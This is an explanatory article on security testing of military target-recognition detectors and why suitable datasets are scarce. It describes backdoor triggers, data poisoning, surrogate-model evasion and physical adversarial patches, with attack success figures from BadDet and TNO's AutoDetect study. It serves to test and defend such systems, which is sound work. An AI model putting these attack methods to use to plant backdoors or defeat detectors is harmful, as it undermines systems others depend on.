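# Datasets for testing the security of military AI: why they are scarce and what can replace them

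## What does a security test of a military AI system measure, and what data does it need?

Armed forces use machine learning to find vehicles, ships and people in images from drones, satellites and other sensors, a task called automatic target recognition (ATR). The model is usually an object detector, a neural network that draws a box around each object in an image, names the object and attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1. It learns from labelled examples. An opponent can either tamper with those examples before training or change the scene that the trained model processes. In a security test, evaluators carry out such attacks and measure how often the system fails in the way an opponent would want.

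Tests of this kind need many images that resemble those the system will process in operations, and the testers need permission to hold the images. Few military datasets meet all three requirements, so researchers and defence agencies have looked to data-sharing agreements, synthetic images, civilian datasets and trials on real systems.

Suppose a company builds a detector that finds tanks and trucks in drone images. It starts from a model that somebody else trained on public photographs and trains it further on 10,000 labelled images from drone flights. (Both the detector and its numbers are fictional.)

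### How an opponent could attack the detector

Most of the vocabulary comes from NIST, the US standards institute. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of its taxonomy, classifies attacks by the stage at which the attacker acts and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model, without altering the model itself, so that it makes an error. An attacker who knows a detector's inner workings can compute how each pixel affects the score for "tank" and change the pixels to lower that score. An attacker without that knowledge can query the model many times and study its outputs, or train a surrogate model, build the attack against it and hope the attack also works on the original. Opponents can seldom query a fielded military detector, so the surrogate is probably the more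 realistic route. A tank crew also can't edit the pixels in a drone's images. They can paint or cover the tank, but the disguise has to work at different distances and angles, in different light and through an imperfect camera.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker inserts or modifies some of the examples from which the model learns. The company in the example may never have looked at most of the photographs used to train its starting model. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoDetect*, a poisoning study from the Dutch research institute TNO, that military developers increasingly rely on open datasets and pretrained models, because working without them is very slow and sometimes impossible. They also assume, plausibly, that nobody inspects a very large open dataset image by image. In a crude attack, the attacker might mislabel so many tanks as trucks that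 the detector becomes useless, but this will usually show up in ordinary performance figures.

A backdoor is harder to notice. The attacker picks a trigger, say a black-and-yellow checked square, pastes it onto the tanks in some training images and deletes those tanks from the labels. The detector learns to ignore tanks with the square but works as before on every other image. Later, the attacker prints the square and fixes it to real tanks so that the detector misses them. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data the model sees in use. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022), an early study of backdoors in object detectors, found that further training on clean data did not remove the backdoor. Anyone who downloads a pretrained model and adapts it may therefore keep a backdoor it already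 contains.

The printed square is an adversarial patch, a term that covers both evasion patches and patches that trigger a backdoor. An evasion patch is computed against a trained model to exploit weaknesses the model already has. A backdoor patch can be almost any distinctive pattern, because its effect comes from poisoned training. A tester could not reliably tell which kind a patch was from a photograph of the patched tank alone.

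Liezenga and colleagues think that patches are the poisoning threat to take seriously in the military domain. Many published attacks add faint noise to the image at the moment of use, so an attacker would have to break into well-protected cameras and networks, whereas anyone can carry a printed patch into the field. The argument depends on military cybersecurity being good, but it seems a fair basis for choosing what to test first.

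An image classifier can only give the wrong label. An object detector has more ways to fail, and Chan and colleagues define four goals for a backdoor attacker. In the tank example, they would look like this:

- Object generation: a square on an empty road makes the detector report a tank.
- Regional misclassification: a square on a tank makes the detector call that tank a truck.
- Global misclassification: one square in the corner of the image turns every tank in it into a truck.
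- Object disappearance: a square on a tank makes the detector miss it.

*ODPure* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors from detectors, gives a shorter list: misclassification, disappearance and generation. There is still much less research on backdoors in object detection than in image classification, and *BadDet+* (2026) describes the subject as "relatively unexplored".

Sources also define terms differently. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, uses "data poisoning" for what NIST splits into five entries, including backdoors. *Adversarial AI in the cyber domain* (Brink, Kamphuis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier TNO white paper, treats a backdoor as code that the attacker adds to the model and lists it separately from poisoning. Anyone comparing results has to check which definition the researchers used.

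### What the test measures

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered:

poisoning rate = altered training images ÷ all training images

If the attacker alters 200 of the company's 10,000 images, the rate is 2%. The rate roughly indicates how much effort an attack takes. An attacker could plausibly slip in enough bad images to make up 2% of a public collection, but usually couldn't control half of it.

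The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked test examples on which the model errs as the attacker intended:

ASR = attacked examples with the intended error ÷ all attacked examples

Suppose testers add the square to 200 tanks in the test images and the detector misses 150 of them. The ASR is 150 ÷ 200, or 75%. This slightly overstates the attack's success, because every detector misses some tanks anyway. If the detector also misses 20 of those 150 without the square, a stricter tester would leave them out and report 130 of 180, about 72%. A bigger problem is that a large square might hide the turret, causing misses that have nothing to do with the backdoor. To check for this, testers can train a second detector of the same design on unaltered data and show it the same 200 tanks with the square added. If it misses 60 of them too, a good part of the supposed backdoor effect is just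 obstruction.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a miss. Chan and colleagues use an "intersection over union" threshold of 0.5, meaning that the area shared by the predicted box and the true box has to be at least half of the area the two cover together. Testers also have to choose the confidence score above which a detection counts. An ASR reported without these thresholds is hard to compare with other results.

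F1 on clean data measures whether the detector still does its job when nobody is attacking. It combines precision (the share of reported vehicles that are real) with recall (the share of real vehicles that the detector reports):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If an untouched test set contains 100 vehicles and the poisoned detector finds 90, misses 10 and raises 30 false alarms, its precision is 90 ÷ 120, or 0.75, its recall is 90 ÷ 100, or 0.90, and its F1 score is about 0.82. A security test must compare this score with that of the detector's clean twin, because the score alone does not measure security. If the twin scores 0.83, an ordinary acceptance test would pass the poisoned detector, as a backdoor attacker intends.

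Many studies of object detectors instead report mean average precision (mAP), which summarises precision and recall over all confidence thresholds for each class and then averages over the classes. The averaging can conceal an attack, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge for disappearing objects. If one class's average precision drops from 60% to zero in a detector with 80 classes, the mAP falls by only 0.75 points. In the two-class tank and truck detector, the same drop would lower it by 30 points.

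AUROC belongs to the defender's side of the test. A method that looks for poisoned examples gives each image a suspicion score, and its user then picks a threshold above which to inspect or discard images. A strict threshold misses poisoned images and a loose one flags clean ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of poisoned images caught against the share of clean images wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under that curve. The same number has a simpler reading, as the chance that a random poisoned image gets a higher score than a random clean one:

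AUROC = (pairs in which the poisoned image scores higher + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs of one poisoned and one clean image

Suppose two poisoned images score 0.9 and 0.4, and five clean ones score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. Matching each poisoned image with each clean one gives ten pairs. The poisoned image at 0.9 scores higher than all five clean ones and the one at 0.4 scores higher than three, so AUROC is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8. Random scoring would average 0.5, and a perfect method would reach 1.

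A detection method with a good AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms, because AUROC does not reflect how rare poisoned images are. Suppose a method catches 90% of the 200 poisoned images in the company's training set and wrongly flags 10% of the 9,800 clean ones. Its user then has to inspect 1,160 images, 980 of which are clean.

### What data the test needs

No single dataset yields all of these numbers. A full test of the tank detector needs five kinds of data:

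- A training set that the testers may alter. They have to paste in triggers, change labels and retrain, once for each poisoning rate, plus once on unaltered data for the clean twin. Access to the finished detector is not enough for this. A test of evasion alone can do without the training set, unless the testers want to build a surrogate model.
- A small set of images that somebody has verified as clean. Many defences need a picture of normal data before they can recognise anything abnormal, for instance to set a threshold. Liezenga and colleagues found this dependence in most of the patch defences they reviewed, and warn that verified data may not be available in practice. Images from the suspect training set obviously can't fill the role.
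- An untouched test set, for F1. The TAID Working Group (2025), in *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)*, a risk guideline for the European Defence Agency, advise that training and test data should differ but represent real conditions equally well. If both contain neighbouring frames from one drone flight, the detector will look better than it is.
- The same test set with the attack added, for the ASR. Using the same images matters, because then the attack is the only thing that has changed. Chan and colleagues insert the trigger into every clean test image and score the result in two ways, once against the labels that the attacker wants and once against the true ones. For disappearing tanks only the true labels are of use, since the attacker's version contains no tanks to score.
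- Images of physical patches in real scenes. A pasted square is always sharp, flat and evenly lit. A printed one creases, collects mud and may cover only a few pixels from a drone's height. Chan and colleagues expect their triggers to work in the physical world too, but the attacked test set they define uses inserted triggers. Somebody has to print the patches, put them on vehicles and fly over them, which makes these images the most expensive of the five. Trials on real systems, such as those that the US defence research agency DARPA plans in its SABER programme, are one way to get them.

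The clean images in this list are also useful for detection methods. To compute an AUROC, testers mix them with images they have poisoned themselves, so they know which images are poisoned. They should not reuse the clean images they used to set up the method, or the AUROC will be too high.

### Size, representativeness and shareability

People who say that military AI lacks data may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

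Size is the simplest requirement. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, a training set of 200 images contains a single poisoned image, which is too few for much of an experiment. With 20 tanks in the test set, each tank changes the attack success rate by five percentage points. Suppose a defence ministry cleared 300 drone images for release, carefully chosen to cover the relevant seasons, flying heights and vehicle types. The images would be realistic and testers could share them freely, but there would be too few for training and testing. Real collections of this size also tend to lack variety. Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in MilCivVeh, their own set of military vehicle images.

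A representative dataset matches the intended use in its sensors, viewpoints, targets, terrain and conditions. The TAID Working Group lists climate, daylight or darkness, sensor position and resolution among the things that commonly differ between test data and the field. Chan and colleagues used COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs. It is big enough for poisoning experiments and anyone can download it, but its trucks are mostly seen from the ground and it has no category for tanks. A backdoor that works on COCO shows that such attacks are possible, but the dataset can't be used to determine how large a patch would have to be on a tank seen from a drone.

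Shareability depends on whether outsiders are permitted to use the data. An air force might hold a large and representative dataset, such as half a million labelled frames that its own drones recorded over the terrain where it expects to fight. If the dataset is classified, the air force's staff can test on it, but outside researchers can't check their results or try a rival defence on the same images. The lack of shared test data is a problem even in civilian research, where Vassilev and colleagues complain that papers on defences are routinely impossible to compare because there are no reliable common benchmarks.

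Permission can also be partial. An outside team that may run a finished detector on secret test images, and add patches to them, can report F1 and an ASR for evasion. To study how the ASR of a backdoor changes with the poisoning rate, the team must also be allowed to alter the training data and retrain the model.

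## What military data can researchers obtain, and why is there so little?

Researchers outside government can download a handful of datasets with military targets, and the most widely used one is about thirty years old. Much of this data is radar. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms an image of the ground from a moving aircraft or satellite and works at night and in bad weather. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) compares fifteen datasets for recognising single targets in SAR images and marks ten of them as open access. Only two of the ten, MSTAR and SAMPLE, contain radar recordings of full-size military vehicles. MSTAR is an American set from the 1990s. SAMPLE pairs simulated images with measured ones and draws partly on MSTAR's vehicles. The other eight show civilian vehicles, ships, aircraft or computer models.

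The table lists the main datasets with military targets, plus a few others that researchers use for military recognition. The radar entries come from Liu and colleagues, and the entry for KIIT-MiTA, a set of drone photographs, comes from *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026). A dash means neither source gives the information.

| Dataset | Origin, year | Sensor and viewpoint | Images | Targets | Access |
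|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | US, 1995 | Aircraft radar, looking down at 15–45° | 14,557 | 10 vehicle types, nearly all Soviet designs | Open |
| QinetiQ | UK, 2004 | Aircraft radar | 4,006 | 9 vehicle types | — |
| OpenSARShip | China, 2018 | Satellite radar | 26,679 | 16 ship classes | Open |
| SAMPLE | US, 2019 | Simulated and measured radar images in pairs | 2,690 | 10 vehicle types, partly from MSTAR | Open |
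| MGTD | —, 2019 | Laboratory radar | 1,728 | Scale models of 2 vehicle types | — |
| FUSAR-Ship | China, 2020 | Satellite radar | 5,243 | 15 main ship classes | Open |
| NUAAminiSAR | China, 2022 | Aircraft radar, circling the target | — | 8 military vehicles, 1 aircraft | — |
| ATRNet-STAR | China, 2025 | Drone radar, looking down at 15–60° | 194,324, counting each image twice | 40 civilian vehicle models | Open |
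| KIIT-MiTA | India, — | Colour cameras on drones | — | 7 military classes | Open, on Kaggle |

"Open" here means that anyone can get the files. The licence may still forbid some uses, so a company would have to read it.

For the drone detector in the tank example, KIIT-MiTA is the closest match. It has colour images taken from the air, with boxes around the targets, and anyone can download it from Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets. But *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026), written at the Indian university the dataset is named after, criticises it for leaving out many real-world scenarios. That study also covers thermal and night-time imagery. None of the datasets in the table is thermal, although armies rely heavily on thermal cameras in the dark. *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025), a survey of drone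 research, also lists MOCO, a collection of military images from drones and ground robots. MOCO was made for captioning systems, which limits its use for testing a detector.

The ship datasets are only loosely naval. Their labels can come from global ship-tracking systems, and warships often don't broadcast their positions, so the labels probably cover merchant ships better than warships. Large aerial datasets exist for civilian objects. For example, xView, from 2018, has more than a million labelled objects in 60 classes such as vehicles, buildings and boats.

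### MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR

DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory released the MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) dataset in the late 1990s. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) describes radar images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres, which show each vehicle from all sides in steps of one degree. Each image is a small cut-out with a single vehicle in the middle. The ten vehicle types include the T-62 and T-72 tanks, several armoured personnel carriers, a howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer.

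In the standard test, researchers train a model on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17° (how far below horizontal the radar points) and test it on 3,203 images taken at 15°, which is a very small change. At the steeper angles of 30° and 45°, the commonly used sets cover only three of the ten vehicle types. The data for all ten types comes from only fourteen individual vehicles: three BMP-2s, three T-72s and one of each other type. Every T-62 image shows the same tank, so a good score on those images can't show whether the model would recognise another T-62 with different fittings.

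More than half of all studies of target recognition in SAR images still use MSTAR, according to Liu and colleagues, even though modern networks reach almost 99% accuracy on the standard test. Part of that accuracy comes from cues in the ground around the vehicles. Results are also hard to compare even though they share a dataset, because there are more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 of the tests under harder conditions, according to Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf.

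MSTAR is large enough for a useful security test. At a poisoning rate of 1%, an attacker would alter about 37 of the 3,671 training images, and the 3,203 test images are plenty for measuring an attack success rate. However, the labels only name the vehicle and don't mark its position. A tester can therefore use MSTAR to study a backdoor that makes a classifier call a tank a truck, but can't use it as it stands to study one that makes an object detector miss the tank. A printed patch would also have little effect, because radar hardly registers paint. An attacker would need an object that changes the radar reflection, such as a metal corner reflector.

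ATRNet-STAR is a large target-recognition dataset meant to replace MSTAR. Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology commissioned a Beijing company to collect and label the data. The project ran from April 2023 to October 2024. A radar on a drone imaged five kinds of scene (city, factory, sandstone, woodland and bare soil) at a resolution of 12 to 15 centimetres. The labels give each vehicle's model and a box around it, so testers can also use the dataset for object detectors. All 40 vehicle models are civilian: cars, buses, trucks and a few special vehicles.

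Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, points out that the published total of 194,324 images counts each image twice, once in slant-range coordinates (distance along the radar's line of sight) and once in ground-range coordinates (projected onto the ground). The public release contains 97,375 ground-range images. Liu and colleagues' breakdown supports this, because they state that their counts cover both coordinate systems, and Shaya's number is exactly half of theirs for three of the five scenes. ATRNet-STAR is therefore about seven times as large as MSTAR, rather than the ten times Liu and colleagues claim.

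Even the lower number overstates the variety. The radar records every view in several versions, using two frequency bands and four polarisations (orientations of the radio wave). For the sandstone scene, the arithmetic works out exactly:

40 models × 4 depression angles × 12 directions × 2 bands × 4 polarisations = 15,360 images

That is 1,920 views of a vehicle, in eight versions each. The versions look different, and some researchers need them, but they aren't independent examples. The main official split also divides the images into training and test sets at random. Shaya warns against random splits because images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical. If a model has trained on one of them, its score on the other is weak evidence of how well it would handle new images.

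### Why there is so little

Some military data don't exist, and owners withhold other data, often to protect secrets. A vehicle's signature is the pattern it produces on a sensor, such as its radar reflections or its heat. An opponent who has a tank's signature can train a weapon to recognize the tank. Images can also reveal the resolution and range of the sensor that took them. Liu and colleagues list data sensitivity first among the obstacles and note that MSTAR's owners never released all of its target samples.

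The standard MSTAR types include no American fighting vehicle. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors on a newer European dataset that also consists mostly of Soviet designs, and its only tanks are T-62s and T-72s. This may reflect secrecy about armies' own vehicles, but it could equally be because armies mainly want to recognise other countries' tanks.

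Secrecy can also keep data out, as in South Korea. *ROK Defense M&S in the Age of Hyperscale AI* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024), a paper on military modelling and simulation, describes defence researchers who work on closed networks. To bring in a pretrained model, they must prove that it carries no risk of viruses or hacking and get approval from numerous officials. They are also held responsible if something goes wrong. Lee and colleagues think this makes people stick to familiar methods. The restrictions also make it hard for researchers with access to secret data to combine them with public data, and outsiders have only the public data.

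Other recordings are missing because nobody could make them. Lee and colleagues give the example of drones, where South Korea may have plenty of data on its own but lacks data on the enemy's. They don't measure this gap, but it is easy to believe. An army can film its own drones and can buy or borrow an old T-72, but it would struggle to get a potential opponent's newest vehicle. Ukraine is an exception, because it films Russian equipment daily and has set up platforms to share some of the data. Events such as a tank burning or driving out of a smokescreen are also hard to record in quantity, and Lee and colleagues call combat experiments prohibitively expensive.

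Researchers have improvised to make up for the shortage. *SAR Image Dataset of Military Ground Targets with Multiple Poses for ATR* describes a radar dataset of two model tanks, a T-64 and a T-72, each 1.7 metres long. Because public radar data were lacking, the researchers put the models on a turntable in front of a radar and varied the gun, the turret and the depression angle to get 26 sequences. For *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) at TNO used photographs from the web. They collected 959 images of 15 vehicle types, including the Leopard and the M1 Abrams. They had 24 training images for each type, or 360 in all, so an attacker who poisoned 1% of them would alter three or four. TNO's MilCivVeh has a similar origin, because Liezenga and colleagues needed military images for *AutoDetect* and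 found too few.

Data for military cyber defence are scarce, as are radar data and photographs. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Digital Sovereignty Control Framework for Military AI-based Cyber Security*, reviewed 52 articles to find out which data developers use. Their examples include simulated command-and-control messages and artificially generated attacks.

Recordings are of little use until somebody labels them. Almost anyone can draw a box around a truck in a clear photograph, but telling a T-62 from a T-72 takes some training, and in a radar image a vehicle may be little more than a cluster of bright spots. Liu and colleagues knew where every vehicle stood, and their annotators worked from deployment records and ordinary photographs, but they still had to give up on some vehicles that were too well hidden. There are no such records for an opponent's vehicles. If the images are secret,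 the annotators also need security clearance, and few people are likely to have both the clearance and the skill.

Annotators must also agree on labeling conventions. In the European dataset, they included the gun barrel in the box around a tank. The detectors, trained on civilian images, occasionally left the barrel out, which lowered their scores even though they had found the tank.

That dataset comes from STORE, a European Defence Fund project, and it shows how contractors come to hold military data. The French company Thales coordinates the project. Its *AI-assisted optronics* lists 20 partners, while ASDNews' *Hensoldt Relies on AI-based Image Evaluation As Part of EDF* (2025) gives 21 partners and funding of 23 million euros. According to Army Technology, they include Safran, Rheinmetall, Hensoldt, Leonardo and Kongsberg, as well as research institutes such as TNO and France's ONERA.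 The partners recorded vehicles at a military site in France and in the snow near Kongsberg, Norway. To compare detectors, they selected 3,316 frames from 80 videos.

Only the partners may use the data, so a university outside the consortium can't repeat the comparison on the same frames, even though European public money paid for the project. The restriction is understandable, because the companies supplied vehicles, sensors and staff, and a dataset that competitors lack has commercial value.

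Incompatible formats also make some existing data less useful. Two American radar datasets of civilian vehicles, Gotcha and CV Domes, come as raw radar echoes, which users have to turn into images themselves. Some recognition methods need the phase of the returning wave, but many other radar datasets contain only the brightness of each pixel, and users cannot recover the phase from that. MSTAR has both brightness and phase, which Liu and colleagues think is one reason researchers keep using it.

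Labels can also be incompatible. The STORE partners wanted to train detectors on VisDrone, a Chinese dataset of civilian drone images, and test them on their own frames. VisDrone has no category for tanks, so they had to merge tanks, trucks and cars into a single class, "vehicle". A tester who did the same could still measure whether a patch makes a detector miss a tank, but not whether it makes the detector mistake a tank for a truck.

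There is little direct evidence that legal limits on footage of people hold back military datasets, though they ought to matter, since about half of the labelled objects in the STORE frames are people. In the EU, footage of identifiable people counts as personal data, and the exceptions for national security don't obviously cover a university that wants a copy. Liu and colleagues name "privacy concerns" as a reason why radar data are scarce, but they may mean secrecy, since the images are of parked vehicles and a similar list a page later says "data sensitivity" instead.

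A government can do more about some of these causes than others. A defence ministry could release data or require access for outside testers in its next contract, but it can't produce recordings of a vehicle it has never seen. This limit matters less for security tests, because testing whether a patch hides a tank doesn't require footage of the opponent's newest model. The ministry's own old footage might be enough, if it were willing to share it.

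### Should armed forces publish more of it?

The main argument for publishing military datasets is that outsiders have found flaws in the public ones. Shaya describes how researchers showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored highly on MSTAR by exploiting the ground around the vehicles. They could show this because they had the images. Shaya, working alone and without needing permission from the Chinese university, re-counted the contents of ATRNet-STAR and found that the background gives away the vehicle there too. Specialists with strong reasons to get the data right made both datasets. If the datasets had been secret, outsiders would have had to trust the accuracy figures without checking them.

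The argument against publishing military data is that an opponent can download it too. Suppose the company in the tank example published its 10,000 drone images. An opponent could use them to train a surrogate model much closer to the real detector, and a patch that fools the surrogate would be more likely to fool the detector. The opponent could also look for gaps in the data. If no image shows a tank under snow, or if tanks are only a few pixels wide when the drone flies above a certain height, the detector may miss tanks in those conditions, and the opponent could choose to move then.

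Estimates of how much the published dataset would help an opponent are mostly guesswork. An opponent who knows nothing about the detector could still train a surrogate on other drone images, so the dataset would help only to the extent that it produces a better surrogate. A dataset that the company uses for testing but not for training would presumably give away less.

Publishing a dataset can also make it less reliable as a test. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf complain that everyone who works with MSTAR knows the test images in advance, which makes the evaluation unrealistic. Developers can tune their methods to those images, even without meaning to. A public test set can now also end up in the training data of a pretrained model. Only the consortium has the STORE frames, so Liezenga and colleagues could be sure that none of the public models they compared had been trained on them.

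Critics of secrecy argue that it hides weaknesses from the owner as well as from the opponent. The few people cleared to test a detector may share its developers' assumptions and overlook the same things. The opponent has its own patches and test range, and may find the weakness first. Cryptographers settled a similar argument long ago. They publish their algorithms so that anyone can attack them, and keep only the keys secret.

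The comparison with cryptography works for detectors but not for everything in a military dataset. A company that learns of a backdoor can retrain its model, much as one can change a key, but an army can't easily change the radar signature of a tank it will use for another thirty years. Publishing that signature would help an opponent for a long time, and outside researchers couldn't repair the damage.

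The strength of the argument for secrecy therefore depends on the data. It looks weak for images of T-72s taken with an ordinary commercial camera. A country that owns T-72s would learn very little from them, and outsiders could use them to test patches on images of real tanks. The argument is much stronger for radar or thermal images of a country's own current vehicles, and for anything from a sensor whose limits are secret. Data owners can also publish a training set and hold back the test set, so that researchers can run poisoning experiments but can't tune their defences to the final test. The owner would have to accept that an opponent could still use the training images to build a surrogate model.

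## What can a test on a small military dataset show?

A small dataset is enough to detect a strong attack, but it is often too small to explain a weak one, to measure rare errors or to predict what would happen with far more data. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga and colleagues, September 2025) ran into these limits when it tested whether a backdoor attack that works on everyday photographs also works on a detector of military vehicles.

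### The attack on MilCivVeh

They used MilCivVeh (Military Civilian Vehicles), a dataset they had put together from public online images. It has 1,456 images with 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks. Four years earlier, Singal and Rao (2021) had released a larger public collection with these classes, *Military and Civilian Vehicles Classification*. It has 6,772 images, though some show aircraft and helicopters. Even that collection is far smaller than COCO, which has 328,000 images.

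Liezenga and colleagues used a modified version of BadDet's global misclassification attack, in which one trigger relabels every object in the image, and chose the military truck as the target class. They proceeded as follows:

1. They blended a colourful patch into the top-left corner of 20%, 30% or 40% of the training images.
2. They relabelled the objects in those images as military trucks.
3. They took pretrained versions of YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, an older and a newer model from a popular family of detectors, and trained them on the altered dataset for 30 epochs (passes through the data).
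4. They measured F1 on the untouched test images and the attack success rate (ASR) on the patched ones.

They did this for nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels across, and used the 20% rate only for YOLOv10. The table gives the lowest and highest results over the nine sizes, and the last column gives the average of the nine success rates.

| Detector | Poisoning rate | F1 on clean images (%) | ASR (%) | Average ASR (%) |
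|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | 94.2 | — | — |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77.4–86.0 | 17.3–28.9 | 21.9 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62.0–75.1 | 35.0–52.2 | 42.6 |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | 94.9 | — | — |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 87.9–92.2 | 5.2–10.0 | 7.6 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 79.9–86.1 | 17.3–39.4 | 23.1 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 64.6–76.7 | 37.1–49.5 | 42.7 |

At a poisoning rate of 30%, the best ASR against YOLOv3 on MilCivVeh was 28.9%. With the same detector and poisoning rate, Chan and colleagues had reached 48.5% on COCO and 75.7% on VOC2007, a smaller set of everyday photographs. At 40%, the best ASR on MilCivVeh rose to 52.2%, but that detector's F1 score on clean images fell from 94.2% to 71.5%, and any developer who compared the two scores would notice that something was wrong. With 20% of the images poisoned, ASR against YOLOv10 never exceeded 10%.

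Liezenga and colleagues conclude that military detectors are vulnerable to the attack but doubt that it is practical, because an attacker would have to alter so much of the data.

### Did the patch cause the errors?

Even the first half of that conclusion is doubtful. The poisoned detectors also labeled objects in clean images as trucks, often about as frequently as in patched images and sometimes more frequently, whereas a backdoor should make that label more common when the patch is present.

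Liezenga and colleagues suspect that the wrong labels caused most of the damage. At a poisoning rate of 30%, tanks are labelled as trucks in almost a third of the training images. A detector that does not use the patch is therefore trained on contradictory labels for tanks and will sometimes predict the wrong one.

Their detailed results mostly support this suspicion. The average ASR rises steeply with the poisoning rate and is nearly the same for both detectors. It shows no clear trend with patch size, whereas *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), a benchmark of attacks on image classifiers, found a strong correlation between the size of a backdoor patch and its success. The 39.4% for YOLOv10 is far above the other eight results at that poisoning rate, yet it came from the smallest patch, which would cover about a thousandth of a 320-by-320-pixel image. That trained detector also had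 the lowest clean F1 score of the nine, and at a 20% poisoning rate the highest ASR and the lowest F1 score again came from the same trained detector.

One exception is the YOLOv3 detector with the 52.2% ASR. It had the largest patch and one of the better F1 scores at its poisoning rate, so the patch may have had some effect there.

Two more detectors would have helped to separate the causes. One is the clean twin, tested with the patch. Chan and colleagues ran this check for disappearing objects and found an ASR below 5%. The other is a detector trained on the same wrong labels but without the patch. If it classified 27% of the test objects as trucks, the patch would account for almost none of a 28.9% backdoor ASR. MilCivVeh is big enough for both checks, so the uncertainty about the patch comes more from the experiment's design than from the dataset's size.

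### Why was the success rate lower than on COCO?

The two experiments differ in many ways, so we can't tell whether the small dataset explains their different results or whether military images are harder to attack.

| | Chan and colleagues | Liezenga and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | VOC2007: 9,963 images, 20 classes; COCO: 328,000 images, 80 classes | MilCivVeh: 1,456 images, 3 classes |
| Patch | Chessboard, 49 pixels wide, 50% opacity | Colourful pattern, 10–50 pixels wide, 80% opacity |
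| Target class | Person, the most common class | Military truck |
| Training | Standard procedure for YOLOv3 | 30 epochs of further training on a pretrained detector |
| Unit of the ASR | Boxes of other classes that change to the target class | Attacked test samples that the detector assigns to the target class |

The patch is probably not the main reason. Chan and colleagues varied the patch on VOC2007 with another detector, Faster R-CNN, and found that its pattern and opacity made little difference. Moving it to a random place lowered the ASR only from 61.5% to 58.9%. The ASR rose to 69.4% when the target was sheep, a much rarer class than people.

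A strong backdoor is also possible with a small dataset. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) describes a face classifier trained on 4,921 photographs, where 30 poisoned photographs were enough for an attack success rate of 95.4%. However, a classifier is easier to attack than an object detector. *DETOUR* (2026), which presents a newer attack on object detectors, points out that a detector has to locate objects as well as classify them.

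The vehicles in MilCivVeh are relatively large, which should have helped the attacker. Chan and colleagues attribute the low success of one of their other attacks to COCO's many small objects.

The training procedure and other settings could matter more than the choice of dataset. Chan and colleagues' regional misclassification attack, which uses a separate trigger for each object, had an ASR of 62.8% against Faster R-CNN on COCO. When *BadDet+* repeated the attack on the same dataset and type of detector, the ASR was 99.5%. Those two results differ by about 37 points, whereas the YOLOv3 results for MilCivVeh and COCO differ by only about 20.

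A tester could test the effect of size with little effort by cutting COCO down to 1,456 images of cars, trucks and buses and running the same attack on it. If the ASR fell from about 50% to 30%, the small dataset or the small number of classes would be the likely cause. If it stayed near 50%, the tester could look at the military images themselves.

A low ASR for one attack is also weak evidence about other attacks. Global misclassification was the least successful of Chan and colleagues' four attacks on COCO. They needed only a nine-pixel trigger and a poisoning rate of 10% to make a detector report a person who wasn't there, with an ASR above 95% on both datasets. They made sheep disappear 37% of the time with 1% of the images poisoned, a higher ASR than most of the MilCivVeh results with 30% poisoned. The newer attack in *BadDet+* reached an ASR of 97% to 99% on COCO for disappearance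 and regional misclassification.

The attacks also differ in how well they survive further training. After Chan and colleagues trained a poisoned YOLOv3 on clean VOC2007 images, the attack success rate was only 14.5% for global misclassification but still 92.1% for object generation. An army that adapts a pretrained detector is therefore more at risk from the attacks that Liezenga and colleagues didn't try.

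### How precise is a result from 150 images?

Liezenga and colleagues don't state how many test images they used. Suppose there were 150, about a tenth of MilCivVeh. Suppose also that each image counts as one attempt, and that the images are independent and drawn at random from the kind of images the tester cares about. The usual approximate formula for a 95% confidence interval is:

ASR ± 1.96 × √(ASR × (1 − ASR) ÷ number of attacked images)

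For the ASR of 28.9%, this gives:

0.289 ± 1.96 × √(0.289 × 0.711 ÷ 150) = 0.289 ± 0.073

So the true rate plausibly lies between about 22% and 36%. That whole range is far below the 48.5% on COCO, so the attack really did do worse here, but the range is too wide to rank the patch sizes. If the true ASR were 22% for every size and each had its own 150 test images, the best and worst of the nine results would typically differ by about ten points through chance alone. The actual difference for YOLOv3 at 30% was 11.6 points. The nine tests presumably shared their images, which reduces this chance variation, but each detector came from its own training run, which adds another source of it.

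Picking the best of nine results also makes the attack look more effective than it typically is. The average for YOLOv3 at 30% was 21.9%, seven percentage points below the best. An attacker who couldn't test all nine sizes in advance should expect a result closer to the average.

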